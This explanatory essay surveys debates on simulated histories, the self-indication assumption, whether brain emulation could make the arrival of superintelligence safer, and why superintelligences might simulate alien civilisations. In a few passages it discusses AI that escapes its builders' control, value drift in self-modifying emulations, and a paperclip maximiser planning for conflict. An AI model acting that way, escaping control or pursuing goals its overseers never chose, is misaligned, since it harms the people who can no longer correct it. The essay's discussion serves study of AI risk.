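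He presented this as a hypothesis and did not think it justified reckless behaviour. Simulators presumably care about their results, so what simulated people do still has effects outside the simulation. Some of our copies would also live in the physical universe, where their decisions have consequences on a cosmic scale.

### How far from the end should we be?

People who discussed the talk online in 2012 soon found a problem. If the search is as efficient as possible and the number of simulated people grows exponentially towards the end, nearly all of them should be a fraction of a second from superintelligence, but we seemed to be years or decades away.

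Whether this is a problem depends on how often the histories split. If each splits into b branches at intervals of length τ, the share of simulated moments more than a time t before the end is about b^(−t/τ). The median distance from the end is τ × ln 2/ln b, which is τ for two-way splits. For the people in Tallinn's audience, t was at least fourteen years, because that much time has passed since the talk without a superintelligence.

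| Interval between two-way splits | Half of all moments fall within | Share more than 14 years from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The last second | Effectively zero |
| 1 month | The last month | About 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 1 year | The last year | 0.006% |
| 7 years | The last 7 years | 25% |
| 14 years | The last 14 years | 50% |

With a split every 25 or 26 days, the share falls to around 10⁻⁶⁰. Tallinn's own advice is that someone who wins a lottery at such odds should conclude that they have misunderstood the rules.

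So the tree makes the audience's position ordinary only if histories split roughly once a decade or less. Splitting this rarely may be efficient. Changing something one second before the end takes almost no computation, because only a second is left to simulate, but it is also almost useless, because the two resulting superintelligences would presumably be nearly identical. An efficient searcher would make changes at points where they lead to a different kind of superintelligence, for example when a different group takes the lead in AI research, and those points may come years before the end.

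This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the theory. Nobody knows how often such a searcher would split its histories, so τ can be chosen to fit almost any distance from the end. The tree is therefore compatible with our being decades away, but it gave nobody a reason to expect that.

### Why simulate beginnings at all?

The same discussion raised the doubt that superintelligences would presumably be more interested in each other's current state than in the primitive creatures who built them. If only one simulated experience in a million belongs to the time before superintelligence, finding ourselves in that time is still a one-in-a-million coincidence. The tree shows why the simulated twenty-first century might be more crowded than the simulated Roman Empire, but not why we are here instead of in the enormous era after superintelligence, which was the coincidence that had first struck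 Tallinn.

Someone, probably Tim Tyler, the critic of whole brain emulation, replied that origins matter if you want to understand which other superintelligences you might run into. The same writer had proposed in 2011 that, to avoid being eaten by expansionist aliens, a civilisation would study how superintelligences arise. In The Origin of Life's *Intelligent Design*, Tyler suggests that future agents might simulate major evolutionary transitions to learn about aliens they could meet.

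The reply fills a gap in Tallinn's argument. A superintelligence that only wanted an interesting conversation could design a partner directly, without simulating the partner's ancestors. It needs to simulate that history if it wants to know which minds really arise, and how often. But the purpose of the search is then prediction rather than communication, which may require a different kind of search. Tallinn's searcher keeps the most interesting minds it finds, whereas a forecaster would also have to count the dull and hostile ones to avoid a badly biased picture of the universe.

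A forecaster would probably also want a differently shaped tree. The million superintelligences in the example above share the first 9,980 years of their history, so a forecaster could learn from them how one planet's history might end, but almost nothing about planets with different biology. To learn about aliens in general, a superintelligence would do better to devote more of its computing to separate trunks and less to late twigs, which would also reduce the traffic jam.

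Another participant in the 2012 discussions accepted the motive for these simulations but expected them to use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each extra simulation would teach it less. Simple sampling has the same diminishing returns. If a tenth of civilisations produce hostile superintelligences, 10,000 independent simulations would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and cutting the error to 0.03 points would take a million. Rare but dangerous kinds of civilisation would justify more runs, though even a small part of an interstellar civilisation's resources could simulate a great many people.

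Tyler also finds it suggestive that the laws of physics are reversible at small scales, since a simulator could then rewind the world and try another path. This is weak evidence, because a simulator can rewind any world by saving copies of its earlier states. Tyler calls his observations far from conclusive, and he gives a chance of around 10% that intelligent design of any kind, including simulation, helps to explain our origins.

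### What the self-indication assumption implies

Tallinn's argument relies on a rule for reasoning from the fact that we exist. The best-known candidate is the self-indication assumption (SIA). As Xu and Shulman (2021) state it in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, you should consider a world more probable if it contains more observers with your exact observations. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one person or nine people wake up in identical rooms, and you wake up in such a room. SIA makes the nine-person outcome nine times as likely as the one-person outcome, so its probability is 90%. Philosophers disagree about SIA, and a rival rule leaves the probability at 50%.

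Stuart Armstrong, who had also spoken at the 2012 summit, applied SIA to Tallinn's tree later that year. Let N be the number of observers whose evidence matches yours, and let X be anything else about the world. SIA replaces the ordinary probability P with

P_SIA(N = n, X = x) = n × P(N = n, X = x) / E[N],

where E[N] is the average value of N. Only observers with your evidence count. SIA therefore gives no direct support to worlds with large populations, unless a larger population also means more people in your situation.

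Armstrong pointed out that it is easy to confuse two questions about the tree. Someone who knows only that they are somewhere in it should expect to be near the end, because most of its inhabitants are. But we can also see what stage our civilisation has reached, and the large number of inhabitants near the end doesn't settle whether anything comes between that stage and superintelligence.

He compared five possible worlds to show why. The table fills in his example with a tree that doubles at each stage. Each civilisation is counted once for every stage it passes through, and the five worlds are assumed to be equally likely initially.

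| World | Civilisations at our stage | Total over all stages | Probability after applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree that ends at our stage | 8 | 15 | 25% |
| The same tree with a further stage after ours | 8 | 31 | 25% |
| A smaller tree with a further stage after ours | 4 | 15 | 13% |
| Unbranched histories, eight at each stage | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| Unbranched histories with a total of 15 | 3.75 on average | 15 | 12% |

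Our evidence supports the tree that ends with us no more than it supports the same tree with another stage to come. That stage would add sixteen later civilisations, but they make no difference because none of them has our evidence. Our evidence also supports the tree that ends with us no more than it supports eight unbranched histories, which might be ordinary physical civilisations that nobody is simulating.

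The conclusion that we are at the end of a tree must therefore come from the prior, meaning the probabilities held before applying SIA. Armstrong showed that a prior would support this conclusion if it made worlds with larger total populations less likely. The worlds with totals of 31 and 32 would then lose probability, and the tree that ends with us would become the most likely. But two other worlds in this example have the same total of 15, so a penalty on population doesn't change their probabilities relative to that tree. The tree's probability therefore can't rise above 8/(8 + 4 + 3.75), or about 51%.

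The analysis also weakens the objection that we should be a fraction of a second from the end. Under SIA, the many people in the final second count against a theory only if simulating them uses computing that would otherwise have simulated people at our stage. With a fixed computing budget it would, so a tree that splits every second is still a poor explanation of our position.

Another difficulty is that SIA favours any theory that packs many people like us into a small total population. Armstrong's extreme case was a superintelligence that obsessively simulates you and nobody else, which only a very low prior can rule out. In a milder case, the superintelligence simulates people in detail only if they live close to the singularity, and uses statistics for all earlier history. Armstrong said we would have to consider the milder case very unlikely from the start to favour the tree, which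 he thought was not unreasonable.

That assumption is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's reasoning. His superintelligences compute shared histories only once because computing power is scarce, and replacing most of those histories with statistics would save even more of it. Doing so would also make lives like ours common, which is what Tallinn wanted to explain, without a branching tree.

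## From 2011: brain emulation as a deliberate path to human-level AI

Most people who wrote about emulation after 2011 were considering whether to speed up its development so that it arrives before AI built from scratch. That decision is much nearer than the scenario in Tallinn's talk, where superintelligences had already filled their part of the universe with computers. People at the 2011 Singularity Summit discussed hastening emulation, and Bostrom analysed the idea at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its supporters see it as a case of differential technological development, or speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

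### What comes with a human copy

An AI built from scratch has only the goals its developers manage to give it, and Eth thinks that specifying values such as fairness or happiness for a machine would be extremely difficult. A faithful emulation avoids this problem because copying a kind person's brain also copies the kindness, without anyone having to define it.

Bostrom objects that preserving human values might require a more accurate emulation than useful work does, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant part of his book. A company could stop improving its emulations once they did accounting well. Bostrom also thinks a cruder kind of emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, would probably come first. Eth replies that brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor mistakes may not matter. This is more reassuring about intelligence than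 about character, since some people with frontal lobe damage keep their intelligence but lose their consideration for others. Even a perfect copy would have only the values of the person scanned, and Bostrom is not sure that human nature is a good template.

Emulations would also be familiar, since psychologists and psychiatrists have long experience of spotting dangerous people but none of spotting dangerous machines. Eth adds that the world already contained seven billion minds of human ability and none of them had taken it over. This is a fair point about one emulation running at ordinary speed, but no person in history has been able to think a thousand times faster than normal and make copies of themselves at will.

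Bostrom answered the argument from familiarity by saying that people would know much less about modified emulations, and that engineers could design an AI from the start to be easy to understand. The second point has held up poorly, because developers train today's language models instead of designing their inner workings, and they only partly understand the result.

A third hope was that emulation would give institutions time to adapt. Emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer, so the change would be more like mass immigration of skilled workers than the arrival of a superior species. But there is also an unusual reason to expect a sudden jump, which is that emulation copies a design evolution has already produced. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology in a locked room nearby. People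 might improve their lock-picking for years without getting any of the nanotechnology, then get all of it at once.

How sudden the jump is would depend on which part of the technology comes last. If scans and neuron rules were ready but computing was scarce, the first emulations would be slow and expensive, and everyone would expect them. If the neuron rules came last, computers would already be cheap, and the first successful emulation could be copied into a large population within weeks. Bostrom also doubted that a slow transition is better in every way. It would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make many competing powers more likely to emerge, which he considered bad.

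None of this makes an emulated researcher safer than the original, because exact copies of scientists who try the same thing are just as likely to build an AI that escapes their control. Any improvement has to come from something that emulation changes, and the main candidate is speed. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson thought might be typical, a team would get through thirty years of safety research in eleven days. But the team could speed up the rest of AI research just as much, so speed helps only if emulations agree to finish the safety work before they build anything dangerous. Eth expects fast minds to find this easier, because their waiting delays the outside world so little. Fast emulations could also give an AI far more human feedback than biological people can.

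Hanson expects workers in an emulation economy to be smarter, more patient and more law-abiding than most people now, which should help them coordinate. But he also expects much fiercer competition, which Eth concedes could push firms to treat safeguards as a luxury.

### Bostrom's two objections

Bostrom raised two problems that remain even if emulations are safe. First, a push for emulation may produce brain-inspired AI instead, because the same research leads to both. Second, AI built from scratch will eventually outperform emulations, so developing emulations first would put humanity through two dangerous transitions rather than the one it would face if AI built from scratch came first.

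The comparison is easier to see with symbols. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if AI built from scratch arrives first. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and d′ the chance that the later transition to AI built from scratch does, with emulations there to manage it. If emulation comes first, the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′).

With invented figures of 30% for d, 5% for e and 20% for d′, developing emulation first gives a total risk of 24%, six percentage points lower than d. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect d′ to be lower than d. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them and they might control it more easily. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build the next system without rushing.

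The risk of getting brain-inspired AI instead can easily outweigh this gain. If brain-inspired AI arriving first carries a 50% risk, then each time a push for emulation changes what comes first, it either saves six percentage points of risk by leading to emulation or adds twenty by leading to brain-inspired AI. The push breaks even only if about 77% of these cases end in emulation. If emulations were good enough managers to cut d′ to 10%, the break-even share would fall to 56%.

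Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk across both transitions is unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem unaided, worry less about brain-inspired AI or competing powers, and expect emulation and AI built from scratch to arrive at about the same time.

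Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three. He plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as the system becomes messier and harder to align with chosen values, then rises above its starting point as the copy becomes close enough to the brain to contain human values of its own. They disagree about the two ends of the curve. Bostrom leaned towards AI built from scratch, while Eth prefers emulation, provided that pursuing it doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first.

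To meet that condition, Eth would fund nanoscale neural probes, which are small enough to record activity inside synapses in a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and a dead, sliced brain has no activity to measure. Designers of brain-inspired AI could probably manage without such detail, since they can invent a substitute for any mechanism they don't understand.

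The probes would still help brain-inspired AI gain on AI built from scratch. Eth argues that they could nonetheless make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because it and emulation would probably arrive close together, and AI built from scratch at a quite different time. A gain of three years can easily change which technology comes first if they are two years apart, but seldom if they are fifteen years apart. The proposal therefore depends heavily on emulation and brain-inspired AI arriving close together. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, does not expect this. In 2021 he guessed that emulation was something like 100 years away, while he wouldn't rule out AI based on the brain's algorithms within 20 or 30. On those dates, better probes would mostly help the technology that Eth wants to avoid.

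### Emulations that alter themselves

The second transition might not require building AI from scratch. Someone with an emulation could make thousands of copies, alter each slightly at random, keep the ones that do best on intelligence tests, and repeat. Livestock breeders similarly select animals without knowing which genes do what. But a change that raises test scores may also alter what the copy cares about, and the people running the process wouldn't know which changes had done so.

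How fast values drift depends on whether they are linked to intelligence. Suppose each round shifts a character trait by s. If the direction is random each time, the typical distance from the original after n rounds is s√n, or 10s after 100 rounds. If the changes that raise intelligence always shift the trait in the same direction, the distance is ns, or 100s after 100 rounds. Testers could reject copies whose character had visibly changed, but hidden changes would still accumulate.

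Long pauses between rounds would reduce the danger by giving the improved copies time to work out how to protect their values. Alternatively, the process could stop once it had produced minds slightly cleverer than any human, who would then turn to designing safe AI. Both methods fail if a rival carries on at full speed, which is an argument for a monopoly on emulation or for strict regulation. One advantage of this route is that other emulations would have plenty of subjective time to watch the process, because nobody can judge a mind's ability without giving it time to work on hard problems.

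The people who volunteer may be badly suited to the job. Early scans would probably destroy the brain, which would attract people with a high tolerance for risk. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so anyone who evolves their own emulation would have to accept creating many damaged versions of themselves. Cautious people would tend to drop out at both stages. Many safety writers expected AI built from scratch to lead to either an excellent future or extinction. A partly corrupted human mind seems more likely to lead to something in between, and perhaps slightly more likely to lead to something worse than extinction, because humans are capable of malice.

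### What AI researchers expected

Trying to get emulation first makes sense only if it has a chance of being first. Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents for "the research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence). Emulation got 0% among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 46% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, respondents could choose more than one approach from a list, and the groups otherwise gave very similar answers.

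The 0% is quite striking because respondents could choose several approaches, so nobody in the most-cited group had to give up a favourite to include emulation. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so a true share of up to about 10% could have produced the same result. Both groups were also biased. Successful AI researchers had built their careers on other methods, while people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence were unusually interested in routes to it, including unconventional ones. The question was also about which approaches would contribute most, not which would arrive first or be safest.

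Holden Karnofsky, whose 2021 essays popularised the term "digital people" for emulations and similar minds, thought such minds might well arrive this century, mainly because AI that automates research could develop them. On that view, emulation is more likely to follow advanced AI than to precede it.

### Does understanding have to come first?

Bostrom's worry about brain-inspired AI is most serious if researchers must understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a brain, because emulation would then have almost no chance of arriving first.

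Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who coined the phrase "whole brain emulation" and founded an organisation to promote it, expects understanding to come first. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he said that the report on the 2007 workshop was not a roadmap and had left out system identification, the work of finding out what function a component performs by measuring its inputs and outputs. The discussion in *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, included a "scan and copy" approach, in which people store a scan until somebody knows how to use it. People can therefore scan a brain long before they understand it, even if they can't build a working emulation until they do.

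Byrnes took Koene to be saying that researchers would understand the brain's algorithms before they could emulate a brain, and he agreed. His reason is close to Lee's, that nobody knows neurons well enough to copy them blindly. Some of what neurons do is so subtle that researchers might never know to measure it without a theory of what the circuit is for.

Byrnes (2023) gave evidence for this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In a nursing mother, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe and program, but researchers took decades to explain how the cells produce it, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A model published in 2008 finally reproduced the pulses. In it, the cells release chemicals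 from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue, a process that a connectome would not show.

Another example is how animals learn to avoid food that made them ill hours earlier. An unfamiliar taste starts two chemical processes in some neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight, which seem to keep a record of the taste until nausea sets in. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data. Byrnes also cites a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Its wiring is known, but after decades of modelling nobody can fully explain how it works.

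Byrnes suspects that copying the brain without understanding it would not be much less work than understanding it. Copying requires a description of every kind of component, while understanding requires a description of every functional part, and he suspects the two numbers are similar. He puts the functional parts at a few thousand at most, because about 20,000 genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body, and he thinks there may be just as many kinds of low-level component. People tend to assume instead that the brain has few kinds of component and many functional parts, which would make copying much less work.

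His opponents include Hanson, who argues that brains keep signals separate from other physical details, so cells can be modelled one at a time. The most detailed recent case on that side comes from the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who debated his plan with Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Dalrymple argues that because people react quickly, individual neurons must respond faster still, which leaves chemicals no time to travel further than across a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and voltages in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that a modeller needs the synapses, the membranes and the amounts of the various proteins embedded in them, and can ignore nearly everything else.

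The physics of diffusion supports the middle step. A molecule takes about x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D is roughly 500 square micrometres per second for a small molecule in water. Crossing a synaptic gap of 20 nanometres takes less than a millionth of a second, while travelling a tenth of a millimetre takes about ten seconds. That is too slow for catching a ball but fast enough to affect a conversation or an afternoon's work. One reader of the debate objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes. An emulation with only the fast processes might resemble H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories.

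The plan includes a way to deal with not knowing what to measure. Researchers could grow organoids, small clusters of human neurons, and record their activity while they are alive, then slice and scan them. They would build a model from the scan and check whether it reproduces the recordings. A mismatch would show that something was missing, even if nobody knew what the circuit was for. But an organoid doesn't do anything, so its activity may never depend on the slow mechanisms that matter in a whole brain. Sandberg worried that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. Even davidad put the chance of a serious obstacle at about 70% for membrane proteins and about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

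On this evidence, Koene and Byrnes have the better argument about emulations that can learn and do research for days. Davidad's approach looks more promising for a brief snapshot of a mind. Both sides agree that the work should start with a human connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the slowest and most expensive step.

Byrnes would have preferred to be wrong, because an emulation that nobody understood would be an excellent tool for AI safety. People could run many fast copies of a trustworthy person but could not do anything else with it. Once researchers understand the design, someone could enlarge the cortex tenfold and replace the person's motives with a drive to raise a company's share price. He thinks that if the knowledge became public, emulations would have at most a couple of years before other brain-like AI appeared.

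A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed avoiding the neuroscience. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record a mouse in detail, and train an artificial neural network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This might produce a convincing mouse, but without the scans the method has the same weakness as training a language model on a diary, because the recordings leave too much out. Many of the circuits behind motivation also lie deep in the brain, where they are hard to record, so a human version might miss the values that made emulation attractive.

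### Does part of an emulation do more harm than none?

In 2026, opponents of emulation research extended Bostrom's worry from brain-inspired AI to every unfinished emulation. They expect progress to be gradual, because some cells, brain regions and timescales are much easier to study than others. They think someone will be able to copy useful parts of a person's brain long before anyone can copy the whole person, and that AI companies will be better at exploiting those parts than the researchers who found them.

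Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers who can't measure some mechanism will be tempted to train a substitute until the whole system performs well. A substitute that works is much easier to find than one that works the way the human original does, so each repair tends to make the emulation more capable but less human. The opponents imagine an emulation that seems human for thirty seconds and then slowly becomes something else as its artificial learning rules take effect. Leaving out the slow learning rules would be safer, but they think such an emulation would be about as useful as a language model, and those already exist.

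They doubt that secrecy would solve the problem, because a project of this size would struggle to keep its methods quiet for the many years it would need. Starting with animals doesn't satisfy them either, because while one team moved on from mice to monkeys, another could take the mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it for its own purposes.

Supporters of connectome mapping reply that it matters which part of the brain is studied. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, where most of the learning that interests AI companies takes place. A wiring diagram of the whole brain would add little to that work, and it would show what the animal had learned rather than how it learned. It would add far more to what is known about the few thousand small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as hunger and, perhaps, compassion. Neuroscientists characterise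 about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 would take three centuries. Understanding these groups might help people give an AI decent motives, and AI companies have shown little interest in them.

This is a good defence of mapping, but it doesn't extend to a project to finish an emulation, because an emulation must also capture the cortex's learning rules. Supporters of mapping mostly accept that, and opponents are much less sure that connectomes alone do harm.

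Another reply is that AI companies are advancing so quickly without neuroscience that a few leaked discoveries would hardly matter. Davidad's 2023 debate also included the suggestion that short timelines might have made the worry about brain-inspired AI moot. The opponents answer that if an emulation could do something important that existing AI can't, the project must at some point put a new and valuable ability into a computer for others to take, and that if it couldn't, there is little reason to build it.

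The dilemma works well against plans in which an emulation makes itself superintelligent and takes charge, but less well against plans that need emulations only because people can trust them. A thousand honest copies of a good engineer could usefully check a more capable AI's work even if they were worse than that AI at everything else, and such a project need not create any ability worth stealing. However, the project would have to reproduce a person's honesty reliably, which opponents say is among the last things an unfinished emulation would get right.

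## 2015 to 2026: why a superintelligence would want to predict distant civilisations

The plans to get emulation first are all meant to make the arrival of superintelligence safer, so they no longer apply once it has arrived. Emulation would matter after that only if a superintelligence had a practical reason to learn about civilisations it has never observed. Tallinn's 2012 talk suggested little motive beyond a wish for interesting company. Later writers have proposed more practical motives, such as defence and trade.

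### Finding out who is there

In 2015 Cannell turned to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a galaxy with billions of Earth-like planets. He thought a young civilisation would solve it by simulation soon after building superintelligence, perhaps around 2050 in our case, long before its first probes could reach other stars. If the simulations suggested that life is common, it would run more of them to estimate whether an older civilisation had already reached its neighbourhood.

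Cannell didn't expect telescopes to help much. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so the minimum is about a hundred times higher at room temperature than in deep space. Advanced civilisations might therefore leave their stars and live in small, cold, shielded computers. They would also hide, since a computer has little defence against a projectile moving at close to the speed of light. Two civilisations that found each other at the same time might cooperate out of fear. Cannell thought one-sided discoveries more likely, which gives each civilisation a reason to find the others first.

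But a simulation can't show which dark object is inhabited. It can only estimate how many civilisations there are and of what kinds, and the number depends mostly on chemistry and biology. One reader of Cannell's argument listed ten points at which a planet might fail to produce a technological civilisation, such as having an unsuitable star or never evolving complex cells. Only the last two, intelligence and technology, have much to do with minds. Brain emulation would therefore add little to an estimate of the number of civilisations, and would be more useful for working out what the aliens want.

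### Deciding how much to arm

*Our Reality*, a 2025 post, describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a goal that humans would find pointless. As it expands through space, it expects to meet other superintelligences and has to decide how many resources to put into weapons. Superintelligences could have almost any goal, but the post argues that the species that build them vary much less. So the AI simulates many species up to the point where they build a superintelligence, and estimates how often each kind of superintelligence results. It runs more simulations of civilisations that arose early, because those will hold the most territory.

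A small calculation shows what this knowledge might be worth. Suppose weapons cost 10% of the AI's resources and work perfectly, while an unarmed AI loses half its resources if its neighbour is hostile. Arming pays if the chance of a hostile neighbour is above 20%. The AI thinks this chance is either 5% or 60%, with equal probability. The average is 32.5%, so without further information it arms and pays the 10%. If simulations could reveal which figure is right, its average loss would fall to

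½ × (5% × 50%) + ½ × 10% = 6.25%.

It should therefore spend up to 3.75% of its resources to get the answer, which is 3,750 galaxies for an AI that expected to own 100,000. If the two possible figures were 30% and 60%, the answer would be worth nothing, because the AI would arm either way.

The post gives eight reasons why it might be wrong. Five are mainly about whether we live in such a simulation. For example, efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers, or most simulations of people like us might have some other purpose. The other three would weaken the motive for running the simulations. Superintelligences may all behave alike for game-theoretic reasons, it may be possible to estimate what they are like with fewer resources, and an AI may conclude that it will never meet one.

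Developing the point about game theory, a commenter argued that a mature superintelligence will be so far removed from its origins that studying its creators would be like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. The commenter added that an AI preparing for war would do better to build weapons and study strategy. This is a good argument about abilities but a weaker one about goals, because an AI that wants something has a reason to stop its goals from changing. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes an extreme case in which a single training process fixes the values that then spread across everything a civilisation can reach. If that is typical, the period just before superintelligence is the right one to study.

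The post also suggests stopping the simulation before the superintelligence appears, since simulating one could be dangerous and others might regard it as a hostile act. This would make the job harder, because the AI would have to guess the rival's final goals from an unfinished history. Another commenter doubted that humans could think of a kind of superintelligence that an advanced AI hadn't already considered.

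Others discussed how an efficient simulator would distribute its runs. To rate a poker program, you could have it play 100 million random hands. Or you could have it play 100 hands from each of 100,000 deals, then 1,000 more from each of the 10,000 deals with the most variable results, for a total of 20 million hands. Applied to history, this method would spend its extra runs on moments when events could go either way. The commenter who proposed it inferred that people in such simulations would see important events depend on unlikely coincidences. The effect might be modest, because the ideal number of runs for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A moment with even odds would get only about five times as many runs as an equally common moment with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

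An AI with admirable values would want to know whom it might meet, just as a paperclip maximiser would. It might even run the simulations for a different purpose, such as checking its philosophy by seeing whether other civilisations arrive at the same values. Somebody objected that it would do better to share what it already knows than to let simulated people repeat old mistakes. The reply was that its approach might contain an appealing mistake, which it would then spread to everybody it taught.

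### Trade and norms without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. In Ngo's example, one civilisation cares only about happiness and another, in a different universe, cares only about truth. Each could serve the other's goal while sacrificing little of its own, and both would gain if they did so.

Suppose that helping costs the giver one unit, by its own standards, and is worth five units to a civilisation whose values the giver has guessed correctly. Let r be how much likelier the other is to help if you help, and let a be the chance that it has guessed your values correctly. Helping is worthwhile if

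5ra > 1.

For a trade to be worth doing, r must be above 20% if the guesses are always right, and above 40% if they are right half the time. Better prediction therefore makes more trades worth doing, provided r counts as a reason to help at all. Decision theorists disagree about that, because your choice doesn't cause the other side's choice.

One commenter on Ngo's post argued that r is probably negligible, because real agents have to use approximations and are extremely unlikely to choose the same ones unless they are exact copies. Exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade. Another commenter pointed out that people already cooperate using rough predictions about strangers and descendants. But people dealing with strangers can learn from their mistakes and lose their reputations, while civilisations in separate universes never find out whether they guessed right.

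Shared norms are another reason to predict distant civilisations. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which might be old civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may live in a simulation. Its members could develop shared norms without contact, by modelling one another's choices and adjusting their own.

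The host could also influence places it never reaches. A distant civilisation might care about how animals fare everywhere, including on worlds the host controls. The host could treat those animals better if it predicts, from its model of the civilisation, that the civilisation follows the norms. A civilisation that works this out has a reason to comply, even though no signal passes between them.

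A new superintelligence would then want to know the norms, which may depend on who the members are. Bostrom mentions several ways to weigh the members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of usable energy. Either would require something like a census, which origin simulations could help provide. But Bostrom allows that the members may be in conflict or have nothing to do with one another, in which case there may be no norms to find.

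### Would they ever meet?

Whether an AI needs weapons depends on whether it will have neighbours. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimated when expanding civilisations would meet. The paper calls a civilisation "loud" if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the space it occupies, and "quiet" otherwise.

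Hanson and colleagues' model assumes that evolution must complete n hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t grows as tⁿ, so with six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no civilisation like ours can appear.

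The model has three unknowns. The timing of events in Earth's history gives a rough number of hard steps, and the assumption that loud civilisations typically start at around our date sets how often they arise. We see none of them, which suggests that they expand fast, because slow expanders would appear as enormous patches in the sky. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them beforehand.

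On these estimates, loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. An expanding AI would therefore have neighbours, but also a very long time to prepare for meeting them.

It could also wait until it saw one. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time, a distance D apart, and both expand at speed s. Their frontiers meet after a time D/2s. Each frontier first receives light from the other civilisation after D/(s + c), where c is the speed of light. As a share of the whole wait, the warning is

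(c − s)/(c + s).

If both civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the time between seeing a neighbour and meeting it is a third of the total wait. At 99% of the speed of light it is only half a percent, but that is still five million years if the wait is a billion. An AI could postpone most of its simulations until it saw another civilisation, and then concentrate on civilisations that match what it saw. The light would reveal the neighbour's position and speed, though probably not its intentions. The main reason to start earlier is that orders from home would take so long to catch up with a fast frontier that the colonists would have to take a forecast with them or make their own.

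If expanding civilisations are rare enough, they will never meet. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves us today can only reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light years. Two civilisations that start today and spread at half the speed of light can meet only if they are now within that distance of each other. By the galaxy count that Hanson and colleagues use, a sphere of that radius holds about 35 billion galaxies. An AI should therefore expect to meet nobody if far fewer than one galaxy in 35 billion produces an expanding civilisation. Hanson and colleagues estimate that about one in a million does, so an AI could still expect to meet others even if that estimate were thousands of times too high.

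If the AI could never meet another civilisation, it would have no use for weapons and little reason to look for hidden neighbours. Acausal trade and cosmic norms would still be reasons to predict distant civilisations, because they only require those civilisations to exist.

The idea of hard steps is itself in dispute. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges it by looking at how life and Earth's environment changed together, though it claims to offer a testable alternative and not a refutation. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, manages without hard steps. His model assumes that self-spreading probes, or something similar, appear at a constant rate λ per galaxy after some starting date and then travel at a fixed speed. The share of the universe they have filled is

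f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed and the dates. At a tenth of the speed of light, with a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion would have been enough.

Kipping's result shows how few expanders it takes to fill the universe, but not whether any exist. To address that question, he uses the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers in our position. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ, the number in unfilled space is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is largest when kλ = 1, which makes the universe about 63% full. People who accept the assumption therefore have some reason to expect neighbours, while people who reject it learn very little from our existence. Kipping also warns that something other than expanding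 probes could explain why we see nobody.

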